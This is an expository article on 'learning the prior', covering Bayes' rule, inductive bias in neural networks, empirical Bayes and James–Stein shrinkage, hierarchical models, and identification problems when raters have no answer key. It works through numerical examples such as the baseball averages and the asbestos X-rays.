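# Learning the prior: how to learn which way evidence should move belief when no feedback says so

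## Priors, evidence and feedback

A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner gives to possible explanations before looking at new evidence. The term comes from Bayesian statistics, which treats belief as a matter of degree and learning as revising those degrees by a fixed rule. Usually somebody chooses the prior. A statistician writes it down, or an engineer builds it into a program without calling it a prior. "Learning the prior" means getting it from experience or human judgement instead. Statisticians have tried this since the 1950s and researchers on human and machine learning since the 1990s. Since 2020 the phrase has also named a proposal for training AI systems on questions that come without an answer key.

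### Bayes' rule

A hypothesis, in what follows, is a candidate account of how the data arise. Its likelihood is the probability that it gives to the data actually observed, and its posterior is its probability once the learner has taken those data into account. Bayes' rule, after the eighteenth-century cleric Thomas Bayes, connects these with the prior: the posterior is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The rule is easiest to use as a comparison of two hypotheses, H₁ and H₂, in the light of data D:

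P(H₁ | D) / P(H₂ | D) = P(H₁) / P(H₂) × P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)

P(D | H₁) is the probability of D if H₁ is true. In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio.

In a medical example from Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* (2016), a patient comes from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones. The patient tests positive on a test that is positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy. The prior odds of sickness are 1:4 and the likelihood ratio of a positive result is 90:30, or 3:1, so the posterior odds are 3:4, a probability of 3/7 or about 43%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100 people in this population, 20 are sick and 80 are healthy, and the test is positive for 18 of the sick and 24 of the healthy, so 18 of the 42 who test positive are sick. The positive result triples the odds of sickness, but the patient is still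 more likely to be healthy than sick. If only one person in a hundred had the disease, the same result would leave the probability at about 3%.

People can often agree on the likelihoods, for instance by trying the test on patients with a confirmed diagnosis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) points out that scientists design experiments so that people can agree on the likelihoods, and any remaining dispute over what a result shows comes from different priors.

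The medical test raises everyone's belief, whatever odds they start from (short of certainty), but evidence in general does not move everyone's belief the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes a researcher who has seen one hundred ravens, all black, and wonders whether the next one will be black. Whether her confidence should rise or fall depends on her prior, because Bayes' rule and the laws of probability do not settle it. It sounds perverse for her confidence to fall, but the same kind of update is ordinary with playing cards.

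Suppose a dealer turns over ten cards and all are black. A trusting onlooker, certain that the deck is a standard one with 26 black and 26 red cards, should lower her probability that the next card is black from 50% to 38%, since 16 of the remaining 42 cards are black. A suspicious onlooker thought beforehand that there was a 10% chance the dealer was using a trick deck of only black cards. Ten blacks in a row come up about once in 3,000 deals from a standard deck and every time from the trick deck, so his odds on the trick deck should rise from 1:9 to about 330:1, and he should be nearly sure that the next card is black. The onlookers saw the same cards and agree about how each kind of deck behaves, but the evidence moves their predictions in opposite directions because they gave the trick deck different prior probabilities.

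### Scoring hypotheses

A prior assigns a probability to a complete hypothesis. The suspicious onlooker's 10%, for example, applies to an account of the whole deck rather than to any one card. This is easy to forget in machine learning, where most of the scores people collect are for single cases, such as a "spam" or "not spam" label on each email. A prior over spam filters would score the filters themselves. It might give more probability to a filter that reacts to forged sender addresses than to one that reacts to the number of commas, before either had sorted any email from the batch at hand.

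Short number sequences show why a learner cannot do without such scores. Take 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. One rule that produces them is doubling, which gives 32 next. Another comes from geometry: put n points on a circle, join every pair with a straight line, and count the regions inside, having placed the points so as to get as many regions as possible. One point leaves the disc whole, two points cut it into 2 regions, and three, four and five points give 4, 8 and 16. Six points give 31. The formula is

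1 + n(n−1)/2 + n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24

Both rules produce the five observed numbers with certainty, so the likelihood ratio is 1:1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. The five numbers eliminate countless other rules but do not help choose between these two, so anyone who predicts 32 is relying on a prior. A sixth number would decide between doubling and counting regions, but other rules fit all six and differ at the seventh.

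An obvious reply is that doubling is simpler, and that a preference for simplicity needs no prior because the mathematics supplies it. This is partly right. MacKay's (2003) textbook chapter *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* considers the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. "Add 4" fits it, and so does a contrived cubic formula that continues with −19.9. MacKay assigns equal prior probability to the two families of rules, arithmetic progressions and cubics. If the starting number and the step of a progression can each be any whole number from −50 to 50, only one of the 101 × 101 combinations yields the data, so the data have a probability of about 0.0001 under that family. The cubic family has three fractions to set where the progression has one step, so it spreads its probability over far more sequences, and this one gets only 2.5 × 10⁻¹². The odds favour the progression by about forty million to one,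 even though the calculation includes no explicit preference for simplicity.

But the ranges that MacKay assumed for the steps and the fractions are themselves priors over the settings inside each family, and he acknowledges that there is "no such thing as inference or prediction without assumptions". The simpler family is also not always the right one. The formula for the circle is a fourth-degree polynomial, from a family with five free coefficients that can pass through any five points. A calculation like MacKay's would penalise that family severely against doubling, so somebody counting regions in a circle would bet heavily on 32 and lose. Knowing where the numbers came from would have prevented the mistake, but the learner must have that knowledge, too, before seeing them.

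### Inductive bias

Nobody writes down a prior when training a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Training usually proceeds by stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A program runs the network on a small batch of examples, measures the error, works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce it, and moves every weight a little in that direction. It then repeats the process with the next batch. The difficulty with the number sequence arises here too. *You Are What You Eat* (Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) points out that many settings of the weights can fit the training data equally well while solving the problem in different ways, so that they behave differently on new cases. Training ends at one of these settings rather than another because of the method's inductive bias, which is whatever leads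 it to select one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. Here, each hypothesis is a whole trained network.

In *Learning the prior*, the post that introduced the proposal of that name, Paul Christiano (2020) says that ordinary training implicitly uses a "somewhat strange prior". Depending on the details, training may produce the network with the smallest weights, the one that SGD reaches most easily, or the one that works best with dropout (switching off random parts of the network during training). He thinks none of these comes anywhere close to what a person would ideally believe after seeing the same data.

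Before training, a program sets a neural network's weights at random, and the network then computes some function. Over many random settings, some functions turn up far more often than others, and these frequencies form a literal prior over functions. According to *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), this prior would be the entire inductive bias of a learner that started from it and followed Bayes' rule exactly. This holds for SGD only as far as SGD approximates Bayes' rule, and the paper acknowledges a rival literature in which SGD itself is an important source of the bias.

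Two papers directly compared SGD with Bayesian inference. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) used a small network learning a function with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. It estimated how often variants of SGD found particular functions that fit the training set, and how probable those functions were under approximate Bayesian inference. It noted possible signs that SGD sometimes diverges from the Bayesian result. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) found that the Bayesian probabilities of functions with no training error ranged over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and that a tiny fraction of simple functions held most of the probability. It also found that SGD mostly arrived at those functions, at rates that correlated well with their Bayesian probabilities. It concluded that SGD acts "to first order like a Bayesian optimiser",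 with smaller departures that depend on the optimiser.

How such a preference trades off against accuracy is also known, at least for the Bayesian ideal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a formula from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that covers neural networks. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, a solution pays a penalty of

n × (average error per example) + λ × log n

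where λ measures complexity and is lower when many neighbouring settings of the weights do almost as well. The solution with the lower total has the higher posterior probability. Say a crude solution has an average error 0.01 higher than an accurate one, and a λ that is 10 lower. At 1,000 examples the crude one pays 10 more for its errors and saves 69 on complexity, so it wins. At 10,000 examples it pays 100 more and saves 92, and the accurate one wins. If the two have the same average error, the error terms cancel and the simpler solution stays ahead however many examples arrive, whether or not it is the one that anybody wanted.

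So the analogy is good enough to calculate with, but loose in several places. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues caution that SGD does not necessarily find the most probable weights. An exact Bayesian, as MacKay notes, predicts by averaging over all models in proportion to their probability, whereas training ends with a single network. Changing the optimiser can change the inductive bias, while a prior in the strict sense does not depend on the method of computation. A statistician can look up the probability that a written prior gives to a hypothesis, but people mostly discover a network's bias by seeing what the network does on new cases.

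### Answers, ratings and raw data

How much a bad prior or a bad inductive bias matters depends on the feedback that follows. A feedback signal is information on whether an output was right, or on which change would make it better. The signal is clearest when the learner sees the right answer. If the program guesses "cat" and the answer is "dog", each weight in the network has a definite direction in which changing it would have made "dog" more likely. In Bayesian terms, hypotheses that gave "dog" a high probability become more probable relative to those that gave it a low one. The prior still matters, since five right answers did not settle the number sequence, though a sixth would have exposed the mistake.

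Often nobody can supply the right answer, so a person rates the output instead. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) proposed a research direction in which a system learns from a user's feedback what counts as success and then trains to achieve it. But raters get tired, misread, and like some answers for bad reasons. Suppose a program summarises long reports and a reader approves one of the summaries. If readers approve 90% of accurate summaries and 30% of inaccurate ones, approval triples the odds that the summary is accurate, just like the positive medical test. Now suppose that for technical reports, readers approve 60% of accurate summaries and 80% of inaccurate ones, because the inaccurate ones drop awkward qualifications and read better. Approval then multiplies the odds of accuracy by 3/4. Whether approval is evidence for or against accuracy therefore depends on how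 readers judge summaries, which the approval alone doesn't show.

An engineer can still train on the clicks, which give a clear direction towards more approval. That direction also leads to more accuracy only if readers tend to approve of what is accurate, and an engineer who relies on it has in effect assumed that they do.

Raw data do not even come with ratings. A hospital may hold a million scans and no diagnoses. A program can cover part of a scan, guess what is there, and check the guess against the scan, but it cannot use the scans to check a guess about whether the patient was ill. If a faint shadow appears on many of the scans, it may be a sign of disease or a quirk of one machine. A learner who sees another such shadow should become more worried about the patient only if it is a sign of disease.

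Neither ratings nor raw data alone determine which way to update a belief. Bayes' rule still gives a definite result once the learner has a prior and likelihoods, but the likelihoods depend on an account of how the ratings or scans were produced, and the learner must already have some opinion about which account is right. More data sometimes settle this, but for some questions it has been proved that no amount of data will.

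In practice the three situations overlap. The "right answers" in a training set are usually somebody's opinion, and Christiano commented under his post that standard image classifiers already, in effect, distill a human overseer's judgements. This matters little when the overseer can reliably tell what the right answer is, as with cats and dogs, but a lot when they can't.

### The puzzle

A learner therefore needs a good prior most where feedback is least able to correct a bad one, but philosophers disagree about where a good prior comes from. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two main parties. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, which is roughly one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability, so they would fault neither onlooker at the card table. Objective Bayesians add that one should spread belief evenly over the possibilities unless there is a reason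 not to. This principle has long been controversial. With the number sequence, for instance, someone would have to decide whether to spread belief evenly over single rules or over families of rules. Neither position gives experience much of a role in choosing the prior.

Learning the prior from experience would be an attractive way out, and the definition of a prior leaves room for it. A prior is what a learner believes before seeing the evidence at hand, so it can draw on evidence from other problems, an approach statisticians used in the 1950s. But it is unclear how the result is still a prior, since beliefs changed by evidence are by definition a posterior. Treating the prior as one more unknown and applying Bayes' rule to it doesn't help, because that requires a prior over priors, then another over those, and so on.

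## Estimating a prior from many similar problems, from the 1950s

The puzzle becomes easier when the same kind of problem keeps coming up. Robbins (1956), in *An Empirical Bayes Approach to Statistics*, imagined a statistician who has to estimate a series of unknown quantities, each from a noisy observation. The quantities all come from one fixed distribution, which would be the right prior for every problem in the series. The statistician knows how the observations depend on the quantities, but not the distribution the quantities come from. If the statistician learned the true answers to the earlier problems, they could tabulate them and use the table as a prior. Robbins pointed out that this rarely happens, and asked whether the earlier observations could be used instead.

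For some kinds of data they do. Suppose an insurer wants to know each driver's accident rate λ, the number of accidents a year that the driver would average in the long run. If accidents happen at random at that rate, the number in any one year, x, follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, for which

λ × P(x | λ) = (x + 1) × P(x + 1 | λ)

Averaging both sides over the unknown prior, and dividing by the overall probability of x accidents, gives the best estimate of λ for a driver who had x accidents:

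(x + 1) × (probability of x + 1 accidents) / (probability of x accidents)

The prior no longer appears, and the insurer can estimate both probabilities by counting drivers. Suppose that of 10,000 drivers, 8,000 had no accident last year, 1,500 had one and 400 had two. The estimate for a driver with a clean record is 1,500/8,000, or about 0.19 accidents a year, and for a driver with one accident it is 2 × 400/1,500, or about 0.53. Using only each driver's own record would give estimates of 0 and 1.

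Robbins called this approach empirical Bayes. Zhang (2003), in *Compound Decision Theory and Empirical Bayes Methods*, recalls that the statistician Jerzy Neyman praised it and a closely related theory of Robbins's as "two breakthroughs". Robbins also posed the harder problem of recovering the whole prior from the observations. For this, he assumed that no two candidate priors produce the same distribution of observations.

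### The shrinkage formula

The calculation is simplest when everything follows the normal distribution, or bell curve. Let each group (a school, say, or a hospital) have a true mean μ, and let z be a reading of it with sampling variance σ², the average squared error of such readings. Suppose the true means themselves vary from group to group around M with variance A. Bayes' rule makes the posterior for μ proportional to

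exp(−(μ − M)² / 2A) × exp(−(z − μ)² / 2σ²)

This is another bell curve. Its peak, which is also its mean, lies where (μ − M)/A = (z − μ)/σ², and solving for μ gives

estimate = M + B × (z − M), where B = A / (A + σ²)

B lies between 0 and 1, so the estimate falls somewhere between the group's own reading and the general mean. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

The statistician doesn't know M or A but can estimate both from the readings. The mean of the readings is about M, and their variance is about A + σ², because the groups differ and each reading is noisy. Suppose the sampling variance is 4, and the readings from many groups have a mean of 10 and a variance of 9. The prior variance is then about 9 − 4 = 5, B is 5/9, and a group with a reading of 16 gets an estimate of 10 + 5/9 × 6, or 13.3. If the variance of the readings had been only 4, noise would have accounted for all of it, and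 the best estimate for this group would have been 10. If the variance had been 104, the estimate would have been 15.8. How far a reading of 16 should move belief about one group therefore depends on the readings from the other groups.

This also explains how something learned from data can be a prior. The distribution with mean 10 and variance 5 is a posterior given the groups already measured, and it serves as the prior for the next group. The same is true of the 1:4 odds in the medical example, which presumably came from counting earlier patients.

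### Stein's result and the baseball players

James and Stein (1961), in *Estimation with Quadratic Loss*, arrived at nearly the same formula without assuming a prior at all. They considered p unknown means with one normal reading of each, all with sampling variance 1. The obvious estimate of each mean is its reading, and the squared errors then add up to p on average. James and Stein proved that if p is at least 3, multiplying every reading by

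1 − (p − 2) / S, where S is the sum of the squared readings

gives a lower expected total, whatever the true means are. With ten means that are all zero the expected total is 2 instead of 10. The advantage dwindles as the means move away from zero, but it never quite disappears. For one or two means, no method beats the plain readings everywhere.

*Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) shows how this fits Robbins's scheme. If the means come from a bell curve around zero with variance A, the right multiplier is 1 − 1/(1 + A), and (p − 2)/S is an unbiased estimate of 1/(1 + A). A version for four or more means shrinks towards the average of the readings instead of zero.

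Statisticians were slow to use any of this. Efron and Morris report that John Tukey, a prominent statistician, had said in 1972 that it would save no more than ten percent in practice. Partly in reply, they used the batting averages (hits divided by attempts, or "at bats") of 18 major league baseball players over their first 45 at bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of the season. They included Roberto Clemente, an exceptionally good hitter, because an extreme case would be a harder test of the method. The other 17 were all the players whom the *New York Times* listed with 45 at bats on either of two dates, since the method required the averages to be equally noisy.

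The method moved every average about 79% of the way towards the mean, on a scale that equalised the noise. The total squared error on that scale fell from 17.56 to 5.01, and the predictions improved for 15 of the 18 players. One of the three exceptions was Clemente, who had started at .400 and went on to hit .346, while the method predicted .290. On plain batting averages, the new error was 28% of the old, according to the textbook chapter *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*. Eighteen players in one season are a small test, but Efron and Morris say they tried no other examples before choosing those in the paper, and the gains were typical of their experience.

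They also had blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. Because some cities had far smaller samples than others, each city needed its own amount of shrinkage. The highest rate was 29% above what the city's age structure would predict, but the figure was so noisy that shrinkage reduced it to 3.5% above. The next city's figure was much more precise and fell only from 21% to 19%. That city now ranked first, so help sent to the city with the highest raw rate might have gone to the wrong place.

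### Using the data twice

The calculation that led to 13.3 may seem suspect because it uses the group's reading of 16 twice. The reading helped set the prior, by contributing to the mean of 10 and the variance of 9, and then served as the evidence.

The statistician could avoid this by estimating the prior from the other groups only. With many groups the result would hardly change, and according to *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, including the group's own reading makes the estimate more accurate. The more serious problem is overconfidence, which leaving the group out does not fix. The shrinkage formula treats the prior variance of 5 as known, although it is estimated from a limited number of groups. Schmidt (2020), in *Hierarchal Bayes*, warns students that a prior chosen to fit the data can overfit, like anything else chosen that way.

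The textbook chapter provides a correction. If the prior variance were known, the posterior variance of the group's mean would be B × σ², or 2.2 here. With N other groups to estimate it from, one should add approximately

2 / (N − 2) × [(1 − B) × (z − M)]²

With 20 other groups, and taking the mean of 10 as known, this adds 0.8. The 95% interval for the group widens from about 10.4–16.3 to about 9.9–16.7. The extra term grows with the reading's distance from the mean, because an error in the amount of shrinkage matters most for extreme groups.

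A fully Bayesian calculation that starts with a very spread-out prior on the unknown variance gives the same correction. Each reading enters the likelihood only once in that calculation, so it doesn't double count the data. The empirical Bayes estimate is best seen as a shortcut to this calculation, and it works well when there are many groups.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model puts a second prior on the hyperparameters, which are the unknown settings of the original prior. I. J. Good, an early advocate, describes the technique in *Some history of the hierarchical Bayesian methodology* (1980) as making probability judgements about one's own lower-level probability judgements. The paper emphasises his own contributions.

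*Bayes Estimates for the Linear Model* (Lindley and Smith, 1972) extended the method to regression, in which a formula predicts one quantity from several others. Its main example came from colleagues who wanted to predict students' grades at 22 American colleges from four test scores. Each college needed its own formula, but a shared prior let the formula for a college with few students draw on data from the others. The researchers fitted the formulas to students from 1968 and tested them on students from 1969. A prior learned from other problems helps most when each problem has little data of its own. With all the 1968 data, between 105 and 739 students per college, the shared prior reduced the average squared error by less than 2%, from 0.5596 to 0.5502. With a random quarter of the data, it reduced the error from 0.6208 to 0.5603, about the same error as using all the data without the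 prior.

When the variances were unknown, Lindley and Smith avoided difficult integrals by using the single most probable combination of values instead of averaging over all of them. They cautioned that this would work only with fairly large samples. Leonard (2021), in *Chapter 4 continued pragmatic seventies*, a memoir of the period, reports a 1996 proof that in one special case, with many groups, the resulting estimates can be far worse than estimates that ignore the other groups.

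### One prior over all the groups

Adding a level looks like the beginning of the regress of priors over priors, but the extra level is optional. Suppose a statistician gives the general mean M a prior with mean 10 and variance 6. Given M, the true means of the groups vary around it with variance 5, and readings have sampling variance 4 as before. The probability of any set of group means is then

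P(μ₁, …, μₙ) = ∫ P(μ₁ | M) × … × P(μₙ | M) × P(M) dM

The integral averages over every possible value of M, so M does not appear on the left. The left side is one fixed prior over all the group means together. Under this prior, each mean has variance 6 + 5 = 11, and any two means have covariance 6 because they share M.

One group then gives a reading of 16. The statistician first updates her estimate of M. The reading varies around M with variance 5 + 4 = 9, so by the shrinkage formula her estimate moves to 10 + 6/(6 + 9) × 6 = 12.4, which becomes the expected mean for every group not yet measured. A colleague who doesn't use M works from the fixed prior over the group means. The covariance of another group's mean with the reading is 6 and the variance of the reading is 11 + 4 = 15, so he also expects 10 + 6/15 × 6 = 12.4. The statistician would say she has learned a better prior for the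 next group, and her colleague would say he has updated his belief about one quantity after observing a related one, but their predictions will always agree, however many groups they measure.

Lindley and Smith derived this single prior for their general model and kept the levels only because they were more convenient in applications. Lecture notes from Imperial College London likewise describe a hierarchical model as just a Bayesian model whose prior comes in parts. Learning a prior in this sense is therefore ordinary updating on a larger problem, one that covers all the groups jointly. Someone who gave each group a separate prior with mean 10 and variance 11 would have the right variances but no covariance, and could measure a thousand groups without learning anything about the next. Fixing M in advance has the same effect, which is why *Hierarchical models*, a set of course notes from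 Princeton University, does not count such a model as hierarchical.

### Groups that may not be alike

All this assumes that data from one group is informative about the others. Lindley and Smith used the condition of exchangeability, an idea from the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti. Quantities are exchangeable for a person if shuffling the labels would not change that person's joint probabilities for them. The quantities may turn out to be very different, as long as the person has no prior reason to expect any particular one to be higher than the rest, or more like some of them than others.

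*The Concept of Exchangeability and its Applications* (Bernardo, 1996) explains the theorem that anyone who judges an unlimited series of quantities exchangeable must treat them as random draws from some common distribution, with a prior over that distribution. Judging groups exchangeable therefore commits a person to a hierarchical model, but the theorem doesn't specify the prior at the top of the model.

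It would often be wrong to judge all the problems exchangeable. In Bernardo's example, men and women of different ethnic groups receive a drug at several doses. Their responses should not all be treated as exchangeable, though those within each combination of dose, sex and ethnic group might be. Lindley and Smith would similarly separate the established varieties in a crop trial from the experimental ones. If the known difference is a number, such as age, the statistician can fit a line and shrink each reading towards it instead of towards one overall mean.

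Unknown differences between the groups do limited harm overall. If the groups are very unlike each other, their readings vary widely, the estimated prior variance is large, and the formula shrinks the readings very little. James and Stein's theorem holds even for unrelated quantities, but it concerns the total squared error, so the estimate for a single unusual group can get worse while the others improve. *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* describes a simulation with ten true means, nine of them between −0.81 and 1.89 and the last at 4. Shrinkage reduced the total squared error from 10.12 to 8.13 but nearly doubled the outlier's, from 1.08 to 2.04.

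Clemente was in this position, and people who followed baseball could have said so beforehand. One remedy is to limit how far each estimate can move from the player's own observed average. With a limit of one standard error, Clemente's prediction becomes .334, close to the .346 he achieved, and the method loses only about a tenth of its overall advantage. Whether to use the limit depends on whether accuracy matters more across the whole list or for Clemente.

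### What stays fixed

In the example with M, someone still had to choose the top-level mean of 10 and variance of 6. They could put a prior on those numbers too, but someone would then have to choose that prior's numbers, and the same integral would still reduce all the levels to a single prior. Demski's 2020 proposal, discussed later, is an attempt to leave no level fixed.

The regress often does little harm, because the top level matters less as groups accumulate. The assumed 10 has 60% of the weight in the estimate of M after one reading, but only 1.5% after readings from a hundred groups. Machine learning researchers later worked out how many problems a learner needs for this in more general settings.

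Claiming complete ignorance at the top level of a hierarchy of priors is not always safe. When Lindley and Smith did this for the variance between treatments in an experiment, their method estimated every difference between treatments as zero.

Some assumptions matter however many groups there are. The estimate of 13.3 relied on the statistician knowing that the sampling variance was 4. Suppose she doesn't know it and has only one reading per group. An observed variance of 9 could be 5 from real differences and 4 from noise, or 1 from real differences and 8 from noise. The estimate for the group with a reading of 16 would be 13.3 in the first case and 10.7 in the second, but the readings would follow the same bell curve in both. Another thousand groups would only give her a more precise estimate of the total variance. To separate the two parts, she needs a different kind of data, such as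 repeated readings of the same group, which differ only because of noise.

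## When more data cannot settle the question: results from the 1970s on

Statisticians call a quantity unidentified if different values of it give the same probability to every set of data they could collect. With one reading per group, the split of the variance between real differences and noise is unidentified. Most priors lose their influence as data accumulate, but a prior on an unidentified quantity keeps some of its influence however much data arrive. A short proof shows which part of the influence remains.

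### The part of a prior that never changes

Split what is unknown into two parts, a and b, so that the likelihood depends only on a. In the variance example, a is the total variance and b is the fraction of it that comes from real differences. Once a is fixed, the data have the same probability whatever b is, so P(data | a, b) = P(data | a). Bayes' rule for b then gives

P(b | a, data) = P(b | a) × P(data | a, b) / P(data | a)

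= P(b | a)

The data never change belief about b given a. The proof holds for any amount of data, so this is true even after a million readings.

*How likelihood and identification went Bayesian* recounts that Bayesians at first disagreed about whether identification concerned the prior, the likelihood or the posterior. Florens and Simoni (2021), in *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis*, report that Joseph Kadane argued in 1974 that it is a property of the likelihood, and so is the same for Bayesians as for everyone else. But a Bayesian with a proper prior, one whose probabilities add up to 1, always gets a posterior for b, even if b is not identified. Dennis Lindley therefore remarked in 1971 that unidentified quantities cause "no real difficulty" for Bayesians. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, agreed that the analysis is always possible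 with a proper prior, but warned that there is "no Bayesian free lunch", because for some quantities the posterior is the same as the prior. San Martín (2018), in *Identifiability of structural characteristics*, says that the role of identification in Bayesian statistics is still open to debate.

### How belief can shift anyway

The theorem is about b given a. Belief about b alone can still change, because it is an average over the possible values of a:

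P(b | data) = ∫ P(b | a) × P(a | data) da

The data change the weights P(a | data), and so change the average. *Bayesian identifiability and misclassification in multinomial data* (Swartz, Haitovsky and colleagues, 2004) gives an example that applies to the schools and hospitals of the earlier hierarchical models. One group's true mean varies around a general mean M with variance 1, and M has a prior with variance 1. Readings of the group depend on M only through the group's own mean. After thousands of readings, the statistician knows the group's mean almost exactly, but her estimate of M has moved only halfway from its prior value to the group's mean. Her variance for M has fallen from 1 to 1/2, and more readings of this group will not reduce it further, though readings of other groups would.

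Sometimes a limits b directly. If the total variance is 9, the real differences can't have a variance of 12. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes this as indirect learning and credits the point to Paul Gustafson, whose 2015 book *Bayesian Inference for Partially Identified Models* covers many such problems.

Florens and Simoni explain that data can shift belief about b on its own if a and b are dependent in the prior. If they are independent, P(b | a) is the same for every a, so averaging it over a gives the same belief about b whatever the data are. The prior also determines the direction of any shift. Suppose one statistician is confident that the noise variance is about 4. If the total variance is 5, she would attribute about one-fifth of it to real differences, and if it is 9, about five-ninths. Her colleague is confident that the variance of the real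 differences is about 4, so his fractions would be about four-fifths and four-ninths. A larger total therefore raises her estimate of the fraction and lowers his. With one reading per group, they could collect data forever without finding out which of them was updating in the right direction.

### Raters without an answer key

The theorem matters a great deal when the data are people's judgements and nobody has the right answers to check them against. Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, cite a finding that about a third of medical articles evaluating a diagnostic test used no well-defined standard of truth. Treating the most senior doctor's judgements as the standard lets that doctor's mistakes distort everyone else's estimated error rates.

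Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, proposed a way to estimate observers' error rates without knowing the correct answers. In their data, five anaesthetists had read forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's fitness for a general anaesthetic from 1 to 4. The model assumes that each patient has a true category, that each doctor has some probability of giving each rating to patients in each category, and that doctors' errors are independent once the true category is given. The algorithm starts with a guess at the true categories, calculates error rates from it, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. The ratings of a doctor who often disagrees with the others end up counting for less.

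Patterns of agreement between raters contain a lot of information. Walter and Irwig count the unknowns for yes-or-no ratings. With R raters there are 2R + 1 unknowns, which are two error rates for each rater and the prevalence, the proportion of cases that are truly positive. The frequencies of the different patterns of ratings supply 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers. Two raters therefore give three numbers for five unknowns, while three raters give seven numbers for seven unknowns.

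In their example, three radiologists looked for pleural thickening, in which the membrane around the lungs thickens, in chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills. All three saw none in 1,513 of the men, all three saw it in 34, and they disagreed about the other 145. Walter and Irwig estimated that 5.4% of the men had the condition, and that the radiologists missed 24% to 36% of the true cases and reported thickening in 1% to 3.5% of the men without it.

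But a second account fits these numbers exactly as well. In this one, 94.6% of the men have thickening, and the radiologists report it in only 1% to 3.5% of those who have it and in 64% to 77% of those who don't. To see why no X-rays could count against it, let p be the prevalence and x₁, x₂ and x₃ the three ratings of one man. The probability of the ratings is

p × P(x₁ | ill) × P(x₂ | ill) × P(x₃ | ill) + (1 − p) × P(x₁ | well) × P(x₂ | well) × P(x₃ | well)

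Exchanging p with 1 − p, and each radiologist's probabilities for ill men with those for well men, swaps the two terms and leaves their sum unchanged. This holds for every pattern of ratings, so the likelihood is unchanged too. In the theorem's notation, a is the pair of mirror-image accounts and b is which of the two is true. With four categories, as in the anaesthetists' data, there are 24 equivalent accounts. The same ambiguity arises when researchers infer people's preferences from their behaviour, or look inside a language model for what it represents as true.

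Walter and Irwig started their calculation from the majority opinion, so it began close to the sensible account. If they had started from the opposite opinion, the same calculation would have ended at that account's mirror image.

A shortage of data is a different problem. Dawid and Skene's calculation put patient 36 in category 4 with near certainty, although four of the seven ratings were 3 (one anaesthetist had rated everyone three times). When Swartz and colleagues reanalysed the data with several priors, they got probabilities between 60% and 98% for category 3. They were estimating 63 unknowns from 315 ratings. More ratings would make that estimate more reliable but would not help choose between mirror images.

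### Ruling out the mirror image

A flat prior is a particularly poor choice here. Swartz and colleagues consider a single rater who sorts patients into two categories, with a flat prior over the prevalence and the error rates. They prove that the expected prevalence is then exactly one half whatever the ratings are, even if the rater calls all of a thousand patients ill. They argue that a prior should distinguish between possibilities that the data cannot tell apart, and that using a flat one is "nonsensical model building".

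The usual remedy is to exclude one of the mirror-image solutions by assumption. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) note in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that models of raters typically have two solutions, one with cooperative raters and the other with adversarial raters and the prevalence reversed. They require every rater to be more likely to call an item positive when it is positive than when it is negative, though a user can lift this restriction.

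The answer depends on how much is assumed. Swartz and colleagues work through a case where one rater puts eight patients out of ten in the first category. With a mildly informative prior and no constraint, their estimate of the true proportion is 64%. Han and colleagues' constraint would make it 67%, and requiring the rater to be right more than half the time in each category makes it 74%.

In Bayesian terms, a constraint gives the mirror image a prior probability of zero. That does no harm for the radiologists, but it would be a bad idea for raters who might really be inverted, perhaps because they read the scale backwards. The statistician could instead put a probability on the constraint and hope that the data would revise it. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* studies this approach and finds that whether the data can revise that probability depends on the models and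 priors. In some cases, no possible dataset changes the odds on the constraint. In others the odds change, but the data may still never fully support or refute it.

### Learning the odds from earlier raters

Suppose three new raters judge whether statements are true or false. Each is either accurate (right 90% of the time) or inverted (wrong 90% of the time), and their errors are independent, as before. There is no reason to expect more true statements than false ones, or the reverse. Two raters of the same kind agree on 82% of statements (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and two of opposite kinds agree on 18%. After a few hundred statements, every pair has agreed about 82% of the time, so the raters are either all accurate or all inverted. By the symmetry above, the likelihood ratio between these two possibilities is 1:1, so their odds stay at the prior odds, even after a million more unlabelled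 statements.

Now suppose that researchers once checked 20 earlier raters against known answers and found 19 accurate and one inverted. Let s be the share of accurate raters in the population from which all these raters come. If every value of s from 0 to 1 was equally probable at first, then after the 20 raters its probability density is proportional to

s¹⁹ × (1 − s)

Statisticians call this distribution Beta(20, 2), and its mean is 20/22, or about 91%. If the new raters come from the same population, the prior odds that all three are accurate rather than all inverted are the average of s³ divided by the average of (1 − s)³:

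(20 × 21 × 22) / (2 × 3 × 4) = 385

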